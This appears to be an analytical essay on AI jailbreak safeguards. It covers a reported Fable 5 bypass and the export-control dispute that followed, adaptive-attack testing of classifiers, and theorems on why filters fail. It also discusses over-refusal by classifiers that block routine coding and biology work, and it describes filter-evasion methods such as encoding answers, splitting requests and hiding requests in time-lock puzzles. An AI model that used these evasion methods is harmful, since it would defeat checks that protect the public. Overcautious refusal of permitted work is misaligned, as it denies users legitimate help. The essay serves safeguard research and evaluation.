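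The well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have got past the restrictions, and published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that getting the model to continue after it has refused is a familiar weakness of language models and leaves the separate classifiers working. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past those classifiers and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. It also searched recent usage and found no sign of one. Schneier (2026) nevertheless treated the bypass as real in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

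This disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's definition is much stricter than the usual one, which covers any help the developer meant to withhold. The rest of the disagreement is about evidence. Screenshots are poor evidence here because Opus 4.8 replies to requests that Fable 5's safeguards block, so a tester could easily credit the wrong model. Anthropic didn't say what had written the answers it said weren't from Fable 5.

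### The Amazon report and the export controls

A different report led to the shutdown. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent decided to restrict access and that President Trump approved the decision.

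The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

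News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg story, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, though it cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The Harvard Law Review notes that the order raised the unsettled legal question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

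The government reversed the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a 26 June letter in which the government credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a technology will reach people who should not have it.

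On the same day, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and share each new safeguard for government testing. It also promised to have staff watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### How serious the bypass was

The public record contains much more of Anthropic's side of the argument than the government's. Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the single exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from Fable 5 that weaker models didn't already offer.

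Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar conclusion. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model that can fix flaws, explain why the fixes matter and write tests to confirm they work. She thinks removing that ability would make the model worse at defence.

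Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. Her colleagues who signed an open letter against the controls had not read it.

Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed anything, while Anthropic calls the finding a minor bypass that reached only the probably harmless requests in its safety margin.

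The comparison with other models is convincing about the flaws in the report but less so about the technique. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted some. Weaker models might be expected to find many of those too. This kind of test can't show whether the same technique would have got Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only a model of its ability could find, which is what a government would most want to know. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but that covers only what the researchers obtained, not what a more ambitious user might have.

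Even so, severity alone doesn't explain the government's response well. On the published descriptions, the UK institute's findings were at least as worrying as Amazon's, since they included several steps of an actual attack, and they had been public for three days when the order arrived. Officials may have had information they did not release. Anthropic, however, played down the problem too much in its 12 June statement. It said that nobody had disclosed to the company even a narrow jailbreak of concern "that led to a harmful result", which is hard to reconcile with its own system card unless "harmful result" means damage to a real victim.

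### Drawing a line through security work

In early July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
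| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

The work in the Amazon report spans more than one risk category. Fixing a known flaw is benign, and finding one that other models can find is low-risk. Code that demonstrates an attack looks like an exploit, which is high-risk. But defenders often test a fix by trying the attack it should stop, so their test can be nearly the same program as an attacker's exploit. Anthropic accepts that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't verify either from the exchange alone.

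The boundary between high-risk and low-risk flaws depends on what other models can find, which a classifier cannot directly check when a request arrives. The boundary also shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model. Requests that a classifier was correctly trained to block in June could be blocked needlessly by September, even if people's methods of attack haven't changed.

### What the 99% figure measures

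Anthropic used a form of rapid response to the Amazon report, training a classifier to target the behaviour it described. The company says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The suspension lasted about two and a half weeks, but this is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic can retrain a detector, because it was also negotiating with the government during that time.

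The figure is a catch rate for one known technique, measured after Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise it. Anthropic didn't publish the number of trials or say how much the trials varied. Even if the classifier had blocked every attempt, Anthropic would have needed about 300 independent trials to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%. It also didn't publish the old classifier's rate for the same technique, so readers can't calculate the improvement.

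The 99% figure also does not cover attackers who change the technique. Retraining worked less well against such attackers in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. A classifier could block 99% of attempts that follow the Amazon report but a much smaller share of attempts by someone who had read the report and was trying to evade the updated classifier.

The 99% figure also doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. When the classifier blocks a request in the Claude apps, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse. If it answers, the block makes a difference only when Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 could not.

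Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model. If Anthropic's account is correct, the center's opinion of the old safeguards makes the original order harder to understand.

### The cost to people writing code

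Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but did not say how much more often. The company's own categories list debugging as benign. Most of the people affected were not security specialists, and many had no reason to expect a cybersecurity filter to interrupt them.

Programmers can notice even a small rise in the classifier's error rate because a coding agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one task. In a hypothetical task of 200 calls, if the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of calls and errors are independent, about 2% of tasks will be interrupted. If the rate rises to 0.05%, about 9.5% will be. In the apps, an interrupted task moves to a weaker model, while developers who connect to Fable 5 directly have to write software to handle the refusals or turn on automatic switching.

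Moussouris had predicted that any repair would slow defenders down, and after the redeployment she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it had. She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so the ones that most need help must work with a model that keeps dropping to a weaker one, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models with fewer restrictions. She also worried that other American companies would adopt oversensitive filters to avoid the same treatment.

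She assumes that defenders would gain more than attackers from a looser filter, which neither she nor Anthropic has measured. Still, the case for this update looks weak on the published evidence. It definitely hindered programmers in order to block work that Anthropic itself considered routine and that other models could do anyway. Its main benefit was probably helping to end the suspension.

### Changes in later versions

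Anthropic next loosened its biology safeguards, which had been the broadest. After the August update to the biology classifier, Anthropic also sent the requests that the classifier still blocked to a stronger substitute, Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to address customers' concerns as well as improve the model, with adjusted safety interventions and new privacy protections for businesses. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as before, but they let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Two months earlier, the company had retrained a classifier to stop one way of getting Fable 5 to find flaws.

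That fits the July categories if other models had since become better at finding flaws, because more of the work would then count as low-risk. It also supports Moussouris's view that such work is too useful to defenders for a general ban to last. The government may still have had reason for concern in June, since Anthropic had two more months to learn how people used the model and still kept a wide safety margin around more dangerous requests.

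Claims of new bypasses continued. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but that expert testers were still trying. Dave Kuszmar's claim that an old jailbreak still worked on Claude in November concerns a different technique from Amazon's, so it isn't a test of the June classifier. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Anyone retesting Amazon's technique on that version would need a new definition of success, because the safeguards are no longer meant to prevent finding flaws in source code.

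## Testing safeguards against attackers who adapt

Anthropic's 99% figure for its retrained classifier came from a fixed test, in which the attack did not change in response to the defence. Most published scores for safeguards come from tests like this. These tests are useful for checking how well a safeguard handles attacks that people have already used, but they provide very little evidence of how well it would withstand someone who can study it and look for its mistakes.

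Suppose a detector blocks 990 of the 1,000 attacks in a stored collection. An attacker who picks one at random gets through 1% of the time, but an attacker who can keep trying only has to find one of the ten that work. If that attack is a universal jailbreak, it will also work on most later requests. The attacker can also write an attack that isn't in the collection.

Stored attacks are usually ones that worked on older models, and developers have often trained on them since. A detector may therefore do well on a public collection mainly because it was trained on it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of four models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted public techniques instead of copying public prompts, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording.

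### The lesson from image classification

Researchers who defend image classifiers against slightly altered pictures had already faced this problem. In 2017, almost none of them tested a new defence with attacks designed for it, but by early 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the defences had improved. They chose thirteen from leading machine-learning conferences, trying not to pick two that used the same idea, and got past all of them. Most added no robustness.

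The designers had usually tried adaptive attacks, but often ones adapted to a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. The hard part was reading each paper and its code to work out which components mattered. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so the team concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

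A poor test can also make a weak defence look strong. An automated attack needs a score that shows which attempts came closer to success. In several of the original tests, that score was unreliable, so the attack could fail even though a successful input existed. One group of designers did not reply, but all the others agreed that the new attacks worked.

### Twelve language-model defences

Researchers testing language models then repeated the old mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most new defences had been tested only against stored prompts, or generic attack programs with small computing budgets. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences. They largely kept each one's original test but replaced the attacks with search programs and human attackers that could adjust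 to what the defence did.

| Kind of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
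| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks that attackers are not supposed to know about | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Every case tried |

Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time.

Of these, the four detectors are the most similar to the runtime safeguards in commercial chatbots, but the similarity is limited. At least three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The attacker also saw each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. Many of the successful attacks looked so ordinary that the detectors could not have caught them without flagging far more harmless text. The 90% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for a large exchange classifier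 like Anthropic's, although the UK institute's automated attack got past an Anthropic system by seeing only its verdicts.

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail. The study is strong evidence against the original claims of near-zero attack success, but it doesn't measure how much harder a defence makes an attack, which matters a great deal to a provider that can ban accounts. Most of the twelve defences target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and the benchmarks differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

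For at least two of the defences, the attacking team included one of the developers. Chawin Sitawarin, a main contributor to the study, had co-written the StruQ paper, and Sander Schulhoff had written the work that the study cites for Prompt Sandwiching. The team recommends that researchers who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand, because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

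*Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026) describes adaptive testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It also cites research in which detectors that read a model's activations failed against attackers who optimised their prompts to make those activations look harmless. That research assumed that attackers had the model's parameters, which they need to calculate how each change to a prompt affects the activations. The result therefore applies directly to detectors on open-weight models, but only indirectly to detectors on models that a company keeps on its own servers.

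### What a test has to specify

Two teams can attack the same safeguard and report very different results because their attackers had different advantages. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since designs leak and attackers can infer a lot by watching a system. In the tests of MELON, the search program succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence, and 95% with full knowledge of its design and code.

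Expert testers often get even more access. OpenAI gave the UK institute the same kinds of inside information for tests of its biological safeguards as it had for GPT-5.6, along with prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some protections removed. It also switched off certain safeguards and account enforcement so that the testers could examine individual components. This access helps testers find weaknesses before criminals do, but it makes the safeguards look easier to break than they would be for an outsider.

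The attacker's budget matters as much as the attacker's knowledge, so a single success rate can mislead. If 20% of attackers break one service in the first hour and no others succeed later, while 5% break another in the first hour but 90% have done so by the hundredth, a one-hour test would rank the second service as safer. Testers should report how the success rate grows with the number of queries, the hours of work and the money spent.

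Testers also need to say what the attacker sees after each attempt and whether accounts can be banned. With bans, the test measures the whole service rather than the classifier alone. Testers can partly measure both by leaving the accounts open, recording every flag, and calculating afterwards when the provider would have closed each account. But an attacker who expects a ban would probably behave more cautiously, which this calculation doesn't capture.

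Definitions of success vary widely. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, whereas Anthropic counted how many questions got sufficiently detailed answers in its bounties. Automatic graders make mistakes, and an attack program may learn to fool the grader instead of the safeguard, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

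A detector that blocks everything would pass any test that measures only attacks. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built and tested layered safeguards around an open-weight model. To make their comparisons fairer, they adjusted every set-up to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they considered impractically high for most real services. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, asks developers to publish false positive rates alongside results for each category of biological risk. It also asks them to report how well the model performs once someone has got past the safeguards, and to give separate results for each major way of offering the model, since an app and a direct connection may have different protections.

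After each fix, the developer has to test again. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier tests and runs new rounds with its latest attacking programs. Both are necessary, because a jailbreak becomes part of a fixed test once the developer trains on it. The retest should also cover subjects the update didn't address. In tests by Timm and colleagues, experts' attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had at least about as many as the older one.

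### Fixed sets, search programs, crowds and experts

Fixed sets of attacks are inexpensive to run and test every model on the same attacks, so they are good for comparisons. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random and another 500 with expert guidance, then ran all of them on four models in July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
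|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the guided attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as random ones. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of random and guided attacks were strongly correlated (0.93). Random attacks, which need no expert guidance, are therefore a good way to find where a poorly defended model is weakest.

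The test is much less informative about the two models that passed. The techniques can combine in over 100 million ways. None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on these models, but even if those attacks were a representative sample, up to 0.3% of all combinations, or about 300,000, could still work. The test also left out every method that adjusts to the model's replies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the result a floor, and says the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not what anyone would pay for one.

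Search programs can make hundreds of thousands of attempts and respond to each result. But they depend on a useful score, as the image researchers found, and on somebody choosing a method suited to the defence being attacked. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a search program succeeded in 69% of cases and people succeeded in all of them. The human result combines the efforts of more than 500 participants in a competition, so it doesn't mean that a typical person does better than the program.

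Crowds bring variety to testing because participants have different languages, professions and habits of thought, and one good idea is enough to find a jailbreak. But participants also have limited time and information, and many give up early. In tests of Anthropic's two-stage cascade, experts found universal jailbreaks that no bounty participant had found, which shows the risk of relying on crowds alone.

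Expert teams can read the design, write their own programs and spend days on one weakness. They are the best choice for estimating what a capable attacker could do, but few such teams exist, and their results are hard to reproduce. A developer can use all four methods, from cheapest to most expensive, and fix the problems found early so that the experts don't spend time on them. Choosing which attacks to use remains a matter of judgment at every stage. In November 2026, the UK's AISI published a case study of how that choice can make tests of a monitor misleading.

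### Expert time to a working jailbreak

The UK's AISI measures a safeguard's strength partly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Both times are for biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. At the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

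The improvement did not extend to everything. Xander Davies of the institute gave further figures in a talk in December 2025:

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different subjects | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biology |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

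A company that publishes only its biology result could therefore be describing by far the strongest part of its defences. Davies (*State of Jailbreaks*, 2025) attributes the improvement to investment in specific safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. In data from a public competition, differences in models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

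In the institute's 2026 results, many of its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 took hours, and its most capable one on Fable 5 took more than two days. These times can't be added to the comparison between 10 minutes and 7 hours, because they concern cybersecurity and the standard of success differs.

The time an attacker must spend to break a defence is a useful measure of its strength. A defence that takes 7 hours to break stops people who would give up after an hour, and it gives the provider more time to notice repeated flags. Time is also easier to understand than an attack success rate, which depends on the mix of prompts in the test.

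But Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". In the headline comparison, the 10-minute result came from finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour result required a new method. If a public method had worked on the second system, breaking it might also have taken only minutes.

Luck matters too. Suppose the chance of success is the same in every hour of searching, so that the probability of finding a jailbreak within t hours is:

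P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/μ)

Here μ is the average search time. If one search takes 7 hours, the 95% confidence interval for μ runs from about 2 hours to about 280. If two systems were equally hard to break and the institute searched each once, one search would take at least 42 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, especially since the companies added new layers of safeguards between the searches, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain.

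The measure also depends on the testers. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Its team had spent two years attacking leading models, and Davies reports that they developed more sophisticated methods each time the defences improved. A safeguard could therefore get stronger while the measured time stayed the same. The institute could separate the effect of stronger safeguards from that of better attackers by occasionally attacking an old system again with its newest methods. As programs take over more of the search, reporting computing costs and the number of queries alongside the hours of human work would also help.

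Finally, the measured time ends when the model complies with the forbidden requests. The institute warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some of its measurements address the first problem by requiring answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model.

### When layers fail together

A test of the whole system is necessary because results for separate layers can't simply be multiplied. Take three checks that each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three for a shared reason, perhaps because all three learned from the same examples. Each check still misses 10% in total. The share of attacks that gets past every check is:

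s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) / (1 − s))^k

Here s is the share of attacks that exploit the common weakness, m is the share that each check misses, and k is the number of checks. With s = 0.05, m = 0.1 and k = 3, the result is about 5%, or about 50 times the 0.1% expected if the checks failed independently.

| Set-up | Attacks that get past everything |
|---|---|
| Three checks with independent mistakes | 0.1% |
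| Three checks with a 5% shared weakness | 5.01% |
| A fourth check added, with the same weakness | 5.00% |
| A fourth check added, with independent mistakes | 0.50% |
| Three checks, with the shared weakness cut to 2.5% | 2.54% |

Adding a similar check here stops almost none of the remaining attacks, while adding one that fails for different reasons stops nine-tenths of them. This fits the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters for prompts and answers, and monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity.

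McKenzie and colleagues found that attacks designed for a layered system got past it far more often than standard attacks did, even when the attackers had no prior access to that system. Their analysis of what attackers can observe suggests ways to make layers harder to defeat.

Developers can make layered safeguards harder to break by not revealing which layer blocked a request. Suppose each of three independent layers fails to stop one attempt in 100. If attackers can see which layer stopped them, they can solve the layers one at a time and combine the solutions, which takes about 300 attempts on average. If they see only a general refusal, they may need to get past all three at once, which takes about a million. Real attackers can do better than guess at random, so the gap would be smaller. A provider should also be careful about selling separate access to the detector that protects its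 own chatbot, because customers could test attacks on that layer alone. Hiding which layer blocked a request also means that honest users learn less about why the system refused.

McKenzie and colleagues also used an output classifier rather than an exchange classifier, because wording that misleads the input classifier may also mislead any other check that reads the prompt. This partly conflicts with Anthropic's finding that reading the prompt and answer together catches attacks that separate checks miss. A system could include both kinds of check, but it would need more computation and would probably raise more false alarms.

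Developers can measure shared weaknesses directly by running every check on each test attack, even if one check has already blocked it, and counting how often all the checks fail. OpenAI's cybersecurity results for GPT-5.6 suggest that the overlap between checks' failures can be large. The test attacks should include some that people or programs developed against the complete system. In the example above, the 5% is a share of a fixed collection, and an attacker who works out what the attacks in that 5% have in common can use the same weakness in every later attempt.

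## Limits that faster updates do not remove

However well a developer tests its safeguards, some jailbreaks will still work on the live service. The number of successful uses before a fix is the rate of successful use multiplied by the delay, which includes the time to detect the jailbreak and the time to repair the detector.

If a jailbreak succeeds 50 times a day, and the developer needs three days to notice it and one more to repair the detector, it will succeed 200 times before it is blocked. An instant repair would only reduce that to 150, because most of the delay comes before anyone notices the jailbreak. If nobody notices it, the total keeps growing.

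Whether 200 uses are tolerable depends on how much help a harmful project needs. Suppose a project needs a model's help on 30 separate days. Four days of access cover about an eighth of that, so the attacker would have to find about eight successive jailbreaks to finish. Now suppose a single answer is enough, and one use in a thousand comes from someone able and willing to act on it. The chance that at least one of the 200 uses leads to harm is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Cutting the whole delay from four days to one would still leave a chance of about 5%.

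Peng and colleagues point out that detection works best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use the same methods as malicious users, because the developer can then learn about a method from a harmless user. A developer can speed up both detection and repair, but it has little control over how much help a harmful project needs. Peng and colleagues therefore want more research on how misuse actually happens.

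### Judging text by its meaning

Even a detector that learned instantly would have to decide which texts are harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter that judges text by its meaning can do this perfectly.

Their first result concerns computer programs and follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. If a filter could always tell whether a program would ever do something harmful, it could also tell whether any harmless program A eventually finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs A and then deletes the user's files, since that program does harm only if A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such filter can exist.

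This proof assumes unlimited memory and programs of unlimited length. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have neither. They cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any possible text, a filter can avoid both wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing text only if an algorithm can decide whether each text breaks the filter's rule. For any other rule, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts.

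This limit is less serious than it sounds, because those texts may almost never come up. Amer and colleagues also prove that for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden while wrongly blocking as small a share of answers as one likes. They add that no general method can construct these filters for every rule. But the result doesn't cover an attacker searching for the filter's mistakes, because such an attacker doesn't follow a fixed pattern of use.

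Perfect enforcement is still possible for narrower rules. A filter can reliably block a list of banned phrases, or check a program by running it if the program is certain to finish within a known number of steps. A monitor can stop a specified action every time, as long as it sees every action and can interrupt it. An operator who doesn't want an AI agent to send files outside the company can block the sending, which is much easier than predicting from the agent's code whether it will ever try. Blocking actions doesn't help when each action is ordinary but the content is harmful, as when an agent writes dangerous instructions to a file.

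Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that a forbidden answer in code is still forbidden if the user can decode it. For any harmless text and any forbidden one, some code turns one into the other. A filter that checks only the answer, without information about the user's codes, can't rule out that a harmless-looking answer is a forbidden one in code, so it can be consistent only by passing everything or blocking everything.

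This argument wrongly treats a possible disguise as a real one. A soup recipe could be a coded message but hardly ever is, and a filter that estimates probabilities can take that into account. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result does not cover filters that use more than the answer. An exchange classifier, for instance, also reads the prompt, which may contain the instructions for the code.

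Their last argument applies to any filter that judges one answer at a time. A user can get a forbidden text past such a filter by asking for it in permitted parts. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this helps only a user who knows how the parts fit together but lacks something they contain. For example, any text can in principle be split into letters, which no useful model could refuse to write, but a user who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already has the text.

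Even a model that could give only two different answers could reveal a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 queries. The filter would fail to stop this, but batch-level monitoring would have a good chance of detecting it. Glukhov and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and make more use of access controls and user monitoring.

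### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference can leave the filter unable to detect some jailbreaks.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve:

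solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on, for t squarings in total. Using more computers doesn't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before.

The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut. For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. Someone who knows the primes can multiply (7 − 1) by (11 − 1) to get 60, find that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2^4 = 16 directly. A real puzzle uses enormous primes and a very large t.

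In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request with a puzzle that takes time to solve, then hides the result in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that a model built to detect and obey hidden messages can exist, which rules out a fast external filter that works for every possible model. They do not show that any commercial model behaves this way. They admit that their example may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. Even so, their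 broader conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety goes further than the theorem if "safety" means an acceptably low risk with a particular model.

This theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, but such a filter costs much more to run. It also does not apply to a filter that reads the model's internal activity, such as an activation probe, which uses the model's own calculations and so would not have to solve the puzzle itself. Only testing can show whether the probe would recognise the result as harmful. The theorem is more of a concern for a cascade that screens everything with a small text classifier first.

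Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail to recognise harmful prompts. They show that some combinations of a model and a standard of harm defeat every efficient output filter, including ones that run for longer than the model. The second result matters only where the harm is hard to recognise from the answer, because otherwise an output filter is easy to build.

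There is less evidence from real models. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) let several kinds of filter use progressively more queries. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. But they identified harmful answers by keywords, so the remaining rate may partly reflect crude scoring.

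None of these results gives a minimum success rate for attacks on a real service or a maximum for the effort needed to find a successful one. They are all compatible with the increase the UK institute reported, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours of expert work. Developers can keep increasing the work an attack takes, even if they can never promise to stop every attack.

### One request, two purposes

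The theorems assume that a text is either harmful or harmless. In practice, that often depends on who is asking. Suppose 100 people ask, in the same words, how a piece of malware avoids detection. Ninety-eight want to remove it from their computers and two want to copy it. A classifier that receives only the text has to treat them alike, so it makes two mistakes if it allows the request and 98 if it blocks it. More training data would give a better estimate of the share of attackers, but it wouldn't separate the two attackers from the 98 defenders.

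The developer can still decide which mistakes are worse. If p is the share of askers who are attackers, blocking is worthwhile when:

p × harm from helping one attacker > (1 − p) × loss from refusing one defender

If 2% of requests come from attackers, refusing them all prevents more harm than it causes only if helping an attacker does more than 49 times as much damage as refusing a defender. That may well be true of some biology questions. Anthropic says it accepted many false positives in biology at Fable 5's launch because misuse could be catastrophic. The August update still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

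Seeing more of a user's activity doesn't always reveal whether they intend harm. The CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity, which found about 35 research efforts of possible concern. The company published five case studies, on subjects including bird flu and new toxins. The users were working scientists who had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic blocked accounts but could not be certain whether the scientists intended harm. If investigators with a month of records can't label these cases confidently, a classifier trained on their labels will have the same uncertainty.

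The law may not settle which science is too dangerous to assist either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the same cases, points to gaps in the federal rules for risky research. Where rules are missing, the developer decides for itself.

### What refusals cost biologists

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake on research tasks. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 tasks written to conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, similar to work on antivenom. One hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein that was identifiable as a toxin only from its sequence.

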